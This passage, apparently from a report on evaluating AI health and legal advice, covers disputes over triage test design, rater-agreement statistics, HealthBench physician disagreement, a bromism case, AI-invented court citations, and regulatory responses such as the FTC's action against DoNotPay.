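The consumer product ChatGPT Health was the subject of a public dispute over test design in 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it medical cases written by clinicians and reported that it underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of emergencies. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). It had to answer using only the information in the message, even if it would normally have asked a question first.

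The 51.6 percent came from two medical problems, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Each appeared once with test results and once without. The researchers ran each of these four cases in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and gender. ChatGPT Health chose too low a level in 33 of the 64 responses, 28 of them about asthma.

A replication that first appeared in March 2026 used cases written by its own researchers, and its title attributed the poor results to the test's format and "not model capability". On one asthma case, three LLMs chose the emergency department 0 to 24 percent of the time when they had to answer with a letter, but 100 percent of the time when they could answer in their own words.

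The result changed when the researchers used the original cases. In a revised version with a more cautious title, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six LLMs on 60 of those cases in four formats. For two of the formats, they reworded the cases as a patient might describe them, without changing the facts.

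| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Urgency too low, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Own words | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Own words | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the LLMs did worse on the emergencies when they answered in their own words. Their failure rate on the four emergency cases tripled between the first row and the third, though the overall scores barely changed.

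Part of the reason is that a judge has to convert each written answer into a letter. For ketoacidosis without test results, the LLMs typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, get medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The LLM judges often scored this advice as C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the LLMs had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D every time.

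A physician who reviewed two of these written answers without seeing the scores also read them as C, but considered C appropriate and the advice safe. Across 15 disputed answers from the whole test, the physician's opinion fell within the reference range only six times. Much of the dispute was therefore about the reference standard rather than what the LLM had recommended. But this was one physician judging a small sample chosen for its difficulty.

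Fraile Navarro and colleagues caution that the LLMs wrote a new answer in each format, so a difference between formats could come from the advice or from how it was scored. They also didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. Their results make the 51.6 percent a poor estimate of how often the product fails, but they don't show that the product is safe. Asthma without test results remained a problem in every format, with at most a third of the answers sending the patient to the emergency department. Either all six LLMs underestimate this case or the reference answer is too strict, and testing a fifth format wouldn't show which.

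About 60 percent of the written answers made the advice depend on information the LLM didn't have, and 37 percent asked the patient a question. None of the formats could score these features, although a real patient could have replied. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's replies in advance, so that the LLM can ask questions during a test before it has to decide.

### Resolving disagreement

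Vals AI had at least two raters score every answer and averaged their scores. If one rater finds an answer flawless and gives it 3 for accuracy, while another finds an error serious enough to make it unreliable and gives it 1, the average is 2. A score of 2 means the answer has minor errors, which neither rater reported. Readers would learn more from being told that a lawyer had found a serious error.

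Vals AI also sent every score of zero to a third rater. This protects a product from an unfairly harsh score, but no similar check catches a generous one, such as when both raters overlook an invented exception to a statute. Panels that care more about safety could instead have a third expert review a sample of the answers that both raters approved.

Before choosing a method, researchers usually report how often their raters agreed. The simple percentage can be misleading when most answers are good. If two raters each approve 90 percent of 200 answers, they would be expected to agree on 82 percent by chance, so agreeing on 85 percent is only slightly better.

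| | Second rater approves | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First rater approves | 165 | 15 |
| First rater rejects | 15 | 5 |

An agreement rate of 85 percent sounds reassuring. But at least one rater rejected 35 of the answers, and they agreed about only five of those. If each rater had rejected 20 answers at random, they would still have agreed on 82 percent, because both would have approved most of them:

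0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, measures how far the raters got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the raters had each approved half of the answers and agreed on 85 percent, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.70. Two panels with the same agreement rate can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

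Careful raters can still have a low kappa when almost all the answers are good, because there are few bad ones to agree about and a handful of borderline cases can bring kappa down. But a low kappa does mean that the panel's list of bad answers depends heavily on who was rating. For anyone who wants to use that list, for example to correct a chatbot, kappa matters more than the 85 percent.

The law professors' preference for Gemini's answers could explain most of their agreement with one another. Two professors who each chose Gemini's answer over a colleague's 76 percent of the time, but whose choices were otherwise unrelated, would agree on about 64 percent of pairs. The professors actually agreed on an average of about 65 percent of pairs for hypothetical cases and questions of doctrine, 68 percent for questions about particular cases or statutes, and 77 percent for policy. By this rough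 calculation, they shared little beyond their preference for Gemini except on policy. Salinas and colleagues, who made the comparison question by question, consider the extra agreement substantial and see it as evidence of a shared professional standard. The preference for Gemini is itself a kind of agreement, since the professors didn't know which answers were Gemini's, but it could reflect a shared taste in writing as well as a shared view of the law.

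### Why physicians disagree

The largest body of evidence on disagreement comes from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built with 262 physicians. It contains 5,000 health conversations, some with laypeople and some with health professionals. Physicians wrote criteria for a good response, such as telling the user to get emergency care. OpenAI also had physicians judge whether particular responses met the criteria, to find out how consistently people apply them.

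In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion and usually judged by two physicians. The physicians said the criterion was met 77 percent of the time and disagreed with one another in 22.5 percent of cases. Treating every case as having two raters gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

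Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in the judgments. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8 percent of the variation, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. Neither the physician nor the criterion accounted for the remaining 81.8 percent.

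That remainder includes real differences between responses, individual physicians' views of particular cases, and inconsistency, meaning that the same physician might judge the same case differently at another time. The data can't separate these. To measure inconsistency, OpenAI would have needed the same physicians to judge the same case twice.

Medical specialty explained little of the disagreement either. No two of the 26 specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. Physicians didn't seem to agree more within their own field, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged, so they could have missed an effect. Physicians disagreed least about responses that were clearly good or clearly bad and most about those in between. This is partly true by definition, because a response that only one of two physicians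 approves counts as both middling and disputed, but a weaker pattern remained after Borgohain and Mariathas adjusted for this.

The most useful finding is that physicians disagreed more often when the user had left out an important fact or phrased the question ambiguously, but no more often than usual when medicine itself had no settled answer. Other physicians had labelled some of the conversations for these two kinds of uncertainty. With the first kind, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. If physicians disagreed about 15 percent of the clear cases, for example, they would disagree about 31 percent of cases of the first kind.

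This is surprising, since one would expect doctors to disagree most about questions that medicine hasn't settled. Perhaps they can agree that a response to such a question should admit the uncertainty. But when a fact is missing, each physician has to imagine it. If a question about chest pain doesn't give the person's age, one physician may picture a student who has been lifting weights and another a retired smoker, and they will judge the same reassurance differently.

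Giving the panel more facts could therefore reduce disagreement a little, but missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict disputes from the wording and length of the responses, and did only slightly better than guessing.

### What the panel can't see

Giving the panel facts the chatbot didn't have has a drawback, but without them the panel reads the same incomplete conversation, which often leaves out a real user's age, medicines and history. *The risks of AI-generated health advice (2026)*, an editorial, gives the example of chatbots that called heartburn probably harmless without considering the patient's history. A rater can object that the chatbot should have asked about it, but can't know whether asking would have revealed a heart condition. Physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas' analysis disagreed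 most often, in 30 percent of cases, about criteria on when a chatbot should seek more context.

The same problem arises in law when a question leaves out facts that seem too obvious to mention. One question in the Vals test concerned a "sponsor" who sold through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers understood that this was about selling securities and got full marks. Some of the AI products answered as if it were about real estate. A human adviser would have asked what was being sold, but the test allowed no follow-up questions.

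The panel also doesn't know what the user did next. JUSTICE found that people who had used a chatbot for a legal problem used 3.7 sources of help on average, such as relatives, government websites and advice lines, and only 6 percent relied on the chatbot alone. An advice line may have corrected the chatbot's wrong deadline before it did any harm, or a relative may have talked the user out of good advice. JUSTICE plans to interview participants about what happened afterwards.

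Finally, the experts on a panel may be judging a competitor. Blinding helps if they would otherwise mark down anything written by an AI, and the law professors preferred the LLMs' answers even though they had little to gain from that result. But self-interest can also shape the criteria. A panel of lawyers might decide that every good answer tells the user to consult a lawyer, and then penalise an answer that explained how to file the form without one, even with the author's name hidden.

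Lawyers can sincerely believe that good advice tells people to hire a lawyer, because they see the clients who tried to manage alone and failed, and are less likely to see the people who succeeded. Hagan found that heavy warnings can discourage people from doing anything at all, and most people who look for legal help online have no lawyer to consult. Including members of the public when writing the criteria, as Hagan did, makes it harder for a profession to define good advice as advice to hire its members.

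Commercial interests can also affect these ratings. Vals AI discloses that at least one of the companies it tested is its customer, and it lets companies withdraw their products before publication. Companies that expect poor results can therefore withdraw, so the published results may overstate the quality of the products lawyers can buy.

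## Doctors, courts and regulators who see the consequences

An expert panel reads the advice but doesn't find out what happened to the person who received it. Doctors and judges usually meet someone whose health or lawsuit has already gone wrong, and they have to infer the advice, which they may never see.

### A man who replaced his table salt

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, reported no medicines or supplements, and had a normal physical examination. His blood tests were stranger. His chloride reading was 126, well above the normal range of 98 to 108, which led to an impossible-looking anion gap. Doctors calculate this gap by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate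 from sodium, and the answer is normally positive:

141 − 126 − 36 = −21

A gap so far below zero suggested that the chloride reading was wrong. The hospital measured chloride with a common type of electrode that also reacts to bromide, a related chemical, so a large amount of bromide in the blood registers as chloride. The doctors consulted poison control, ruled out other explanations and concluded that bromide poisoning, or bromism, was the most likely cause. Bromism was well known in the early 20th century, when many remedies for insomnia and anxiety contained bromide, but few doctors see it now.

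Within a day of admission, the man was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. He could not explain what had happened until treatment eased his psychosis. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of the reference range. He stayed in hospital for three weeks and was still stable, without medication, two weeks after leaving.

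The doctors could be confident that bromide had poisoned the man, since they had measured it, it explained his symptoms, and he improved as it left his body. They knew much less about the advice, because they had no record of the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, but Eichenberger and colleagues think the answer probably concerned some other purpose, such as cleaning.

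They also asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and mentioned that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. ChatGPT could have given the man a similar answer, but nobody knows whether it did. The answer he got was dangerous if he had asked about food, but otherwise it may have been correct chemistry that he misapplied. He might also have made the substitution without ChatGPT, since he had studied nutrition, distilled his own water and already followed an extremely restrictive diet.

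Later accounts sometimes go beyond the evidence. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) write in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* that the user fell ill after following advice on reducing his salt intake. Psychiatric Times (2025) reports that the laboratory results didn't point to bromism until his exposure became known, but by their own account, the doctors suspected bromism before they heard about the experiment.

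That order of events shows how easily a doctor could miss the advice. The blood tests led doctors to the bromide, but only the patient could connect it to ChatGPT. Most bad advice doesn't leave such an unusual trace. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman to stop taking her blood pressure tablets and she has a stroke a year later. The hospital sees many strokes, and its doctors have no particular reason to ask about a chatbot. Eichenberger and colleagues suggest that clinicians should consider where their patients get health information. Asking would help with the patients who come in, but not with those a chatbot wrongly persuaded to stay at home.

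### Citations that a court can look up

A court has an advantage over the emergency department because its case file may include some of the AI's work. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented citations and similar errors. It listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

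People without lawyers account for most of them. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers and that most of the rest of the 2,000-odd decisions come from people representing themselves. National figures vary:

| Country | Share involving people without lawyers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | Analysis of Charlotin's data by the company LawDistrict |
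| United Kingdom | 64% | 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed incidents |
| Australia | 81% | 295 cases in a separate university database |

The American figure comes from Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, the British one from Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, and the Australian one from Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*. Lee's category also includes lawyers and unrepresented companies acting for themselves, and another 18 percent of his entries were mixed or unclear.

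Invented cases are easy to catch because a citation states where to find the decision. Free Law Project, the non-profit where Hicks works, has a free tool that checks a citation against more than 18 million others. The opposing lawyer also has good reason to check, since a fake case can discredit the whole filing. A tenant could use the same tool before sending anything to the court, so this part of a chatbot's legal advice is hardly a credence good.

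Other errors take more work to find. LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors from the American cases by type, and Hicks describes what it takes to catch most of the types.

| Error | Share of recorded errors | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 53% | Look up the citation |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | 26% | Read the case |
| The quotation is false | 20% | Search the judge's opinion |
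| The filing omits a good argument | Not counted | Know the client and the law |

A Colorado decision from September 2026 involved several of these errors. Antonio Miller, a service member representing himself, was suing the state over taxes on his restaurant. After a magistrate judge recommended dismissing his claims, he filed objections. Judge Nina Wang found that some of his citations looked AI-generated and that one stated the opposite of what the case had decided. She struck out the faulty objections and refused to let him file corrected ones. National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies* points out that a quick check misses errors about real cases, so someone has to read the opinion to find them.

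Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models, which is plausible, but the remaining errors may also be harder to notice. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), a federal appeals court said in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law. If models stop inventing cases but still misread real ones, the count will fall faster than the number of errors.

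### The claim that nobody brought

Suppose the tenant with the eviction summons files the defence the chatbot recommended, with every citation correct, and loses. The judge rules on the landlord's notice and may never hear about the broken heating, so the judgment will look sound even though the tenant lost because of the advice. The landlord's lawyer, who would have exposed a fake citation, has no reason to mention the heating.

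Judges normally rule on the arguments the parties make. They can give some help to people without lawyers, but they can't ask about facts they don't suspect. If the chatbot had advised the tenant to move out without a fight, no judge would have seen the case.

In a test of AI-written briefs that Hicks cites, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A lawyer who knows the client and the case can catch these errors, but people who represent themselves don't have that check.

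The result of a case doesn't settle whether an AI's legal advice was good. Self-represented plaintiffs in American federal courts lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, so a loss is weak evidence against a chatbot. The Decoder reports that these plaintiffs brought about 11 percent of federal civil cases for two decades and 16.8 percent, or 41,490 cases, in fiscal year 2025. Two unpublished papers found no apparent change in how often they win. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* also mentions data suggesting that courts dismiss AI-drafted lawsuits earlier and more often than others.

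AI can help and harm many people who sue without changing the win rate. If the number of lawsuits doubles and 4 percent still succeed, twice as many people win and twice as many lose. Some of the new winners may have had good claims they would never have filed without a chatbot, while some of the new losers paid a $405 filing fee and spent months on claims a lawyer would have talked them out of.

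### Why the records can't give an error rate

The number of failures that a doctor or a court records depends on more than the quality of the advice:

recorded failures = people advised × share given harmful advice × share of those failures that someone recognises

Courts can record the same number of failures for two chatbots even if one gives harmful advice 20 times as often as the other. Suppose a million people ask each chatbot about a legal problem. If the first gives harmful advice to 1 percent of them and courts recognise a fifth of those failures, there will be 2,000 recorded failures. If the second gives harmful advice to 20 percent and courts recognise one failure in a hundred, there will also be 2,000.

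Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. This seems fair for invented citations, which courts are good at catching, but it is little evidence about the rest of what chatbots tell people about the law. His database is also unusually complete, and nobody publishes a similar list of, for example, people who took the wrong dose at home. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* explains that lawyers' errors are comparatively easy to track because court proceedings are public and lawyers face sanctions for false claims.

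Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Lee warns that his percentages don't establish who makes more errors. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed 114 cases involving lawyers and found that they came overwhelmingly from solo practitioners and small firms. Those lawyers may use AI more carelessly, but there are also a great many small firms, and a lawyer at a large firm has more colleagues who can catch a fake case before it reaches the court.

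Successes are even harder to count. A judge has no reason to mention that a tenant's correct filing came from a chatbot, and someone whom a chatbot rightly told to rest doesn't visit a doctor to say so. A doctor who has seen three patients harmed by AI advice therefore can't tell whether it was three out of ten or three out of a million. The three cases are still useful, because a company can add a case like the sodium bromide one to its safety tests the next day, without waiting for an error rate.

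### A robot lawyer that nobody had tested

Regulators can act before anyone shows that a specific piece of advice was wrong. In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint against DoNotPay, a subscription website that called itself the "world's first robot lawyer". The FTC charged that the company had no evidence for its claim that the service could stand in for a human lawyer.

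In passages quoted by Techdirt, the FTC alleged in its complaint that DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice from most of its law-related features. It also alleged that the company had not employed or hired lawyers to do this testing, and had not trained its technology on a comprehensive and current body of law. DoNotPay advertised that it could check a small business's website for violations of federal and state law using only an email address, a claim the FTC called false or misleading. DoNotPay's own website attributed an admiring quotation to the *Los Angeles Times*, but Gizmodo reports that it came from a site where high-school students post their own articles.

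DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also barred the company from advertising that a service performs like a human professional unless it has evidence, as the FTC explained in letters to members of the public.

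The FTC's order doesn't establish how good the advice was. Some subscribers may have received good letters about parking tickets, and others may have lost a claim without knowing why. The FTC objected that the company was selling advice whose quality neither its customers nor its own staff had measured. The remedy is limited, because a company can comply by making more modest claims and still not test anything.

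### Utah's audits and prescription trial

A regulator that wants to know how often advice is bad has to examine work that nobody has complained about. Utah tried this when its Supreme Court opened a "regulatory sandbox" in 2020, a supervised scheme that lets companies offer legal services in ways that the usual rules forbid. Most of these services are not AI, but the regulator's definition of harm suits AI advice well. It covers three situations:

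- the customer gets an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result
- the customer fails to exercise a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice
- the customer buys a service that is unnecessary or inappropriate

The last of these is overtreatment, and the middle one includes the case of the tenant whose heating went unmentioned. Customers rarely notice either, so lawyers who audit the work can find harm that a count of complaints would miss. An auditor reading a housing file can check whether the tenant had another defence, if somebody wrote down the facts about the flat.

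In medicine, Utah began a trial in January 2026 in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. This avoids the selection problem, since the physicians see good decisions as well as bad ones, but 250 is a small number for finding rare errors. If 1.2 percent of renewals were wrong, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of finding no errors in 250. At that error rate, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 wrong ones. The physicians also see only the information the AI collected, so they would miss a side effect the patient hadn't mentioned.

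### Who pays for bad advice

Liability protected customers well in the laboratory markets, where the experimenters could enforce it perfectly. Outside the laboratory, people who receive bad advice from AI still bear much of the loss.

By March 2026, American courts had imposed fines or other monetary sanctions on at least 24 self-represented litigants for their use of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Australia's Fair Work Commission ordered a former Aldi employee to pay 1,230 Australian dollars in costs. It found that he had relied on AI-generated arguments for an unfair dismissal claim that he should have realised was bound to fail.

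I think these two duties are quite different. It is reasonable to expect litigants to check that a case exists, and Judge Wang was right that a false citation wastes the court's time whoever files it. But people want a lawyer to tell them when a claim is hopeless. A rule that makes laypeople pay for failing to recognise this themselves assumes that they could judge the advice.

The companies' terms also place responsibility on users. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the bromide case, a spokesperson pointed to terms stating that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition (*Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*). Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that OpenAI also said at the time that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. Terms of service don't necessarily decide how a court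 would rule, but they add another issue for an injured user to argue.

It is still unsettled whether the provider can be made to pay. In March 2026, an insurer sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. A bill before New York's legislature would ban generative AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue chatbot owners who break the ban.

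The insurer brought the lawsuit, not the woman who took the advice. She may still think the advice was good. An insurer that has to defend a case it thought it had settled notices the cost immediately and can pay lawyers to sue. Liability that depends on someone noticing the harm will tend to protect insurers and employers before it protects a tenant who got bad advice.

The New York bill would avoid some of these problems of proof, since a ban doesn't require anyone to show that the advice was bad. It would also take good advice away from people who have no lawyer.

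### What the public expects

People in England and Wales expect much more protection than this. In *AI in Legal Services*, Keating and Gosling (2026) report research for the Legal Services Board, which oversees lawyers' regulators there. Sixty members of the Board's public panel took part in workshops, 40 joined an online community, and a representative sample of 1,000 people answered a survey.

Participants considered the story of David, a warehouse worker in 2035 who is refused sick pay and can't afford a solicitor. A free AI app gives him quick, confident advice and drafts his letters to the tribunal. The advice relies partly on outdated law and partly on American and Australian law, so he loses and has to pay some of his employer's costs. The app has no complaints process, and its listing makes users fully responsible for their decisions.

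The survey asked what people would expect of such an app before they learned how the story ended:

| Expectation of the free app | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Updated with all legal changes, or all important ones | 87% |
| Covers only the law of England and Wales | 52% |
| Some form of complaints process | 89% |
| Complaints process with a real human | 66% |

People aged 65 and over were generally more sceptical of AI, yet 73 percent expected the app to keep up with every change in the law, compared with 67 percent overall. Keating and Gosling see a risk of overconfidence here. Someone who distrusts AI in general may still assume that anything sold as legal advice must meet some standard.

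Participants insisted most firmly on a minimum guarantee of accuracy, no consequential action without consent, some human oversight, redress for harm and protection of personal information. They accepted advertisements or fewer functions in free tools, but not greater danger. In the survey, 55 percent expected free AI assistants to usually or always offer compensation, and 70 percent expected this of paid ones.

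Support for strict rules was weaker than these demands suggest. When asked about a stringent minimum standard enforced by the government, 47 percent of respondents leaned towards the view that it would protect users from harm, while 28 percent leaned towards the view that it would limit innovation and stop affordable tools from helping people who can't pay for legal support. Among respondents from ethnic minorities, 33 percent leaned towards the first view and 45 percent towards the second. Keating and Gosling suggest that this group may want more change in the legal market. One possible reason is that people whom lawyers have served badly have less to lose from an imperfect alternative.

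David's story also makes redress look easier than it would be. The participants read that the app had used Australian law, so they knew he had something to complain about. Someone in David's position would know only that he had lost. Unless the tribunal explained what was wrong with his argument, he might blame the judge or his employer's lawyer and never use the complaints process that 89 percent of people expect.

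## Family members and caregivers as judges of the help given

A tribunal or hospital usually sees someone only after the advice has caused harm. A relative who lives with the recipient may have been there throughout. She knows whether he took his tablets, how he slept and what he was like a month ago. But people often ask her about things she did not see. A doctor may ask how much pain he is in or what treatment he would want, and she may be asked whether a chatbot's answer was helpful.

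A family member or caregiver may be asked to report what they observed, estimate what the person receiving help feels or wants, or judge whether the advice was correct. Being good at one of these tasks doesn't make them good at the others.

### Scratching and itching

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Its guidance on measuring how patients feel and function in trials, *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), distinguishes two kinds of report from relatives. In an observer-reported outcome, someone who sees the patient in everyday life reports signs, events or behaviour. In a proxy-reported outcome, someone answers as if they were the patient. The FDA accepts observer reports but discourages proxy reports, even for patients who can't answer for themselves.

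Only the patient knows how badly something itches, so a parent who rates a child's itch is guessing, but the parent can report how often the child scratches. Similarly, a parent can report how often a child held their stomach in the last hour, but not how severe the pain was. A relative who only reads the questions aloud or writes down the patient's answers isn't a proxy, because the answers are still the patient's own.

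FDA also suggests setting a minimum amount of contact between observer and patient, and keeping the same observer throughout a trial. A son who visits only on Sundays can't report how his mother slept on Wednesday. FDA leaves anything that requires medical judgment to clinicians. It was writing about patients' health rather than the quality of advice, but deciding whether a chatbot was right about a medicine also requires medical judgment.

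The rule against estimating a patient's pain can leave pain unrecorded. A man with advanced dementia, for example, may be in pain without doing anything that his family recognises as a sign of it.

### Where relatives and patients agree

Researchers can test relatives' estimates by comparing them with the answers of patients who can still respond. *Do neurooncological patients and their significant others agree on quality of life* compared brain tumour patients' ratings of their own quality of life with ratings by the people closest to them. The two groups agreed fairly well on physical functioning, sleep, appetite and constipation, and less well on emotional and social functioning, fatigue and pain.

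This roughly fits FDA's distinction, since a wife can see that her husband left his dinner but not how tired he feels. Two results don't fit. Agreement was good on changes in taste, which nobody else can observe, perhaps because patients complain about them at meals. It was poor on seizures, which are easy to see. Relatives may report seizures more accurately than patients do, because people often don't remember their own.

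Even on most of the scales where patients and relatives agreed poorly, their average ratings were less than 5 points apart out of 100. Some relatives must have rated too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled out. A researcher comparing two groups of patients could therefore use relatives' ratings of pain, but a doctor relying on them to choose one patient's painkillers would be taking a bigger risk.

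*Neurocognitive impairment and patient-proxy agreement on health-related quality of life evaluations* covers 500 patients with aggressive brain tumours. It measures agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

| Patients | Lowest agreement on any topic | Highest agreement on any topic |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| No cognitive impairment (19%) | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Cognitive impairment (81%) | 0.23 | 0.81 |

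Agreement varied most for the patients who are most likely to need a proxy. Low agreement may mean that the relative misjudged the patient or that the patient could no longer report accurately, and the comparison can't show which.

Adding more raters helps a little. *Evaluating the quality of life of cancer patients* collected ratings from patients, relatives, physicians and nurses. When one of the four ratings differed greatly from the rest, it was most often the patient's. Six patients reported a high level of physical fitness, while all three other raters thought they could manage only moderate to very light activity. The researchers suspect that such patients' answers were unreliable. This is reasonable for fitness, which the other three had observed, but three observers who agree about someone's pain could all be wrong. The study also found no reason to prefer relatives to doctors and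 nurses as judges of general quality of life.

A relative's answer may also depend on whose opinion they are asked to give. In a study of 120 orthopaedic patients, *How are you doing in the eyes of your spouse?*, Tol, Kuipers and colleagues (2021) distinguished between how the relative rates the patient's health and how the relative thinks the patient would rate it. For example, a daughter may believe that a bad hip has ruined her father's life but know that he would call it a nuisance.

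### Predicting what a patient would choose

Estimating a patient's wishes matters most when the patient can't decide. Most American states then turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who must make the decision the patient would have made. A 2006 review found that surrogates predict that decision correctly about 68 percent of the time. The figure combines 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007).

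Patients said what they would want in imaginary situations, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. One scenario asked whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart after a stroke had left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine. More than 90 percent of the 151 scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life, so the 68 percent is weak evidence about everyday choices, such as whether someone would put up with a side effect. Surrogates may also do worse in real decisions, which they make under stress and grief.

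A coin toss would guess a patient's choice correctly 50 percent of the time, but comparing surrogates with that figure can make them look better than they are when most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, after a stroke.

| | Patient wanted the drug | Patient refused it |
|---|---|---|
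| Surrogate predicted yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicted no | 4 | 1 |

In one of the study's four scenarios, surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96 percent of the time, but a stranger who answered "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. Surrogates recognised only one of the five patients who would have refused, although knowing the person should help most in those cases. Across all four scenarios, raw agreement was 76.5 percent, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was never above 0.18.

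Shalowitz and colleagues deliberately tested a similar shortcut. Their rule predicted that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 percent of the same cases, which were easier than average. Several studies found that physicians predicted worse than surrogates. Relatives may well know more than doctors about what a patient wants, but in these scenarios they predicted it hardly better than a rule based on general opinion.

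The evidence is mixed on whether discussing a patient's wishes beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. In the 2006 review, it made no difference, and neither did letting patients choose their own surrogate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found a median accuracy of 71 percent. It includes one study where surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate, and another where surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values with a researcher. But according to *I Wish I Knew*, earlier discussions seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. If so, family discussions can have the same effect as the AI advice in the trivia experiments, leading people to guess when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know.

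### Parents and caregivers as raters of AI advice

Researchers have mostly asked caregivers for their impressions of medical advice rather than testing whether they can judge if it is correct. In an early study, *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT* (Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues, 2024), 116 parents rated texts about children's medication, sleep and diet. An expert wrote some of the texts, and ChatGPT wrote the others under an expert's supervision. Parents saw little difference between the two, but where their ratings differed, they rated ChatGPT's text as more trustworthy and accurate.

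The University of Kansas announced the finding as showing that parents trust AI more than health care professionals when they don't know who wrote the text. This overstates the finding, because a professional had supervised the AI's text. Lynch (2024), in *ChatGPT needs expert supervision to help parents with children’s health care information*, quotes Leslie-Miller as saying that some early drafts from the AI contained incorrect information. Parents' ratings of the supervised text can't show whether they notice mistakes. Showing them those early drafts would have tested this.

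In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 191 American caregivers to rate GPT-4o's answers to questions about children's infections. The researchers deliberately left out qualities that take medical expertise to judge, such as whether an answer was harmful or followed current guidelines. They kept "accuracy" but defined it as how correct the answer seemed.

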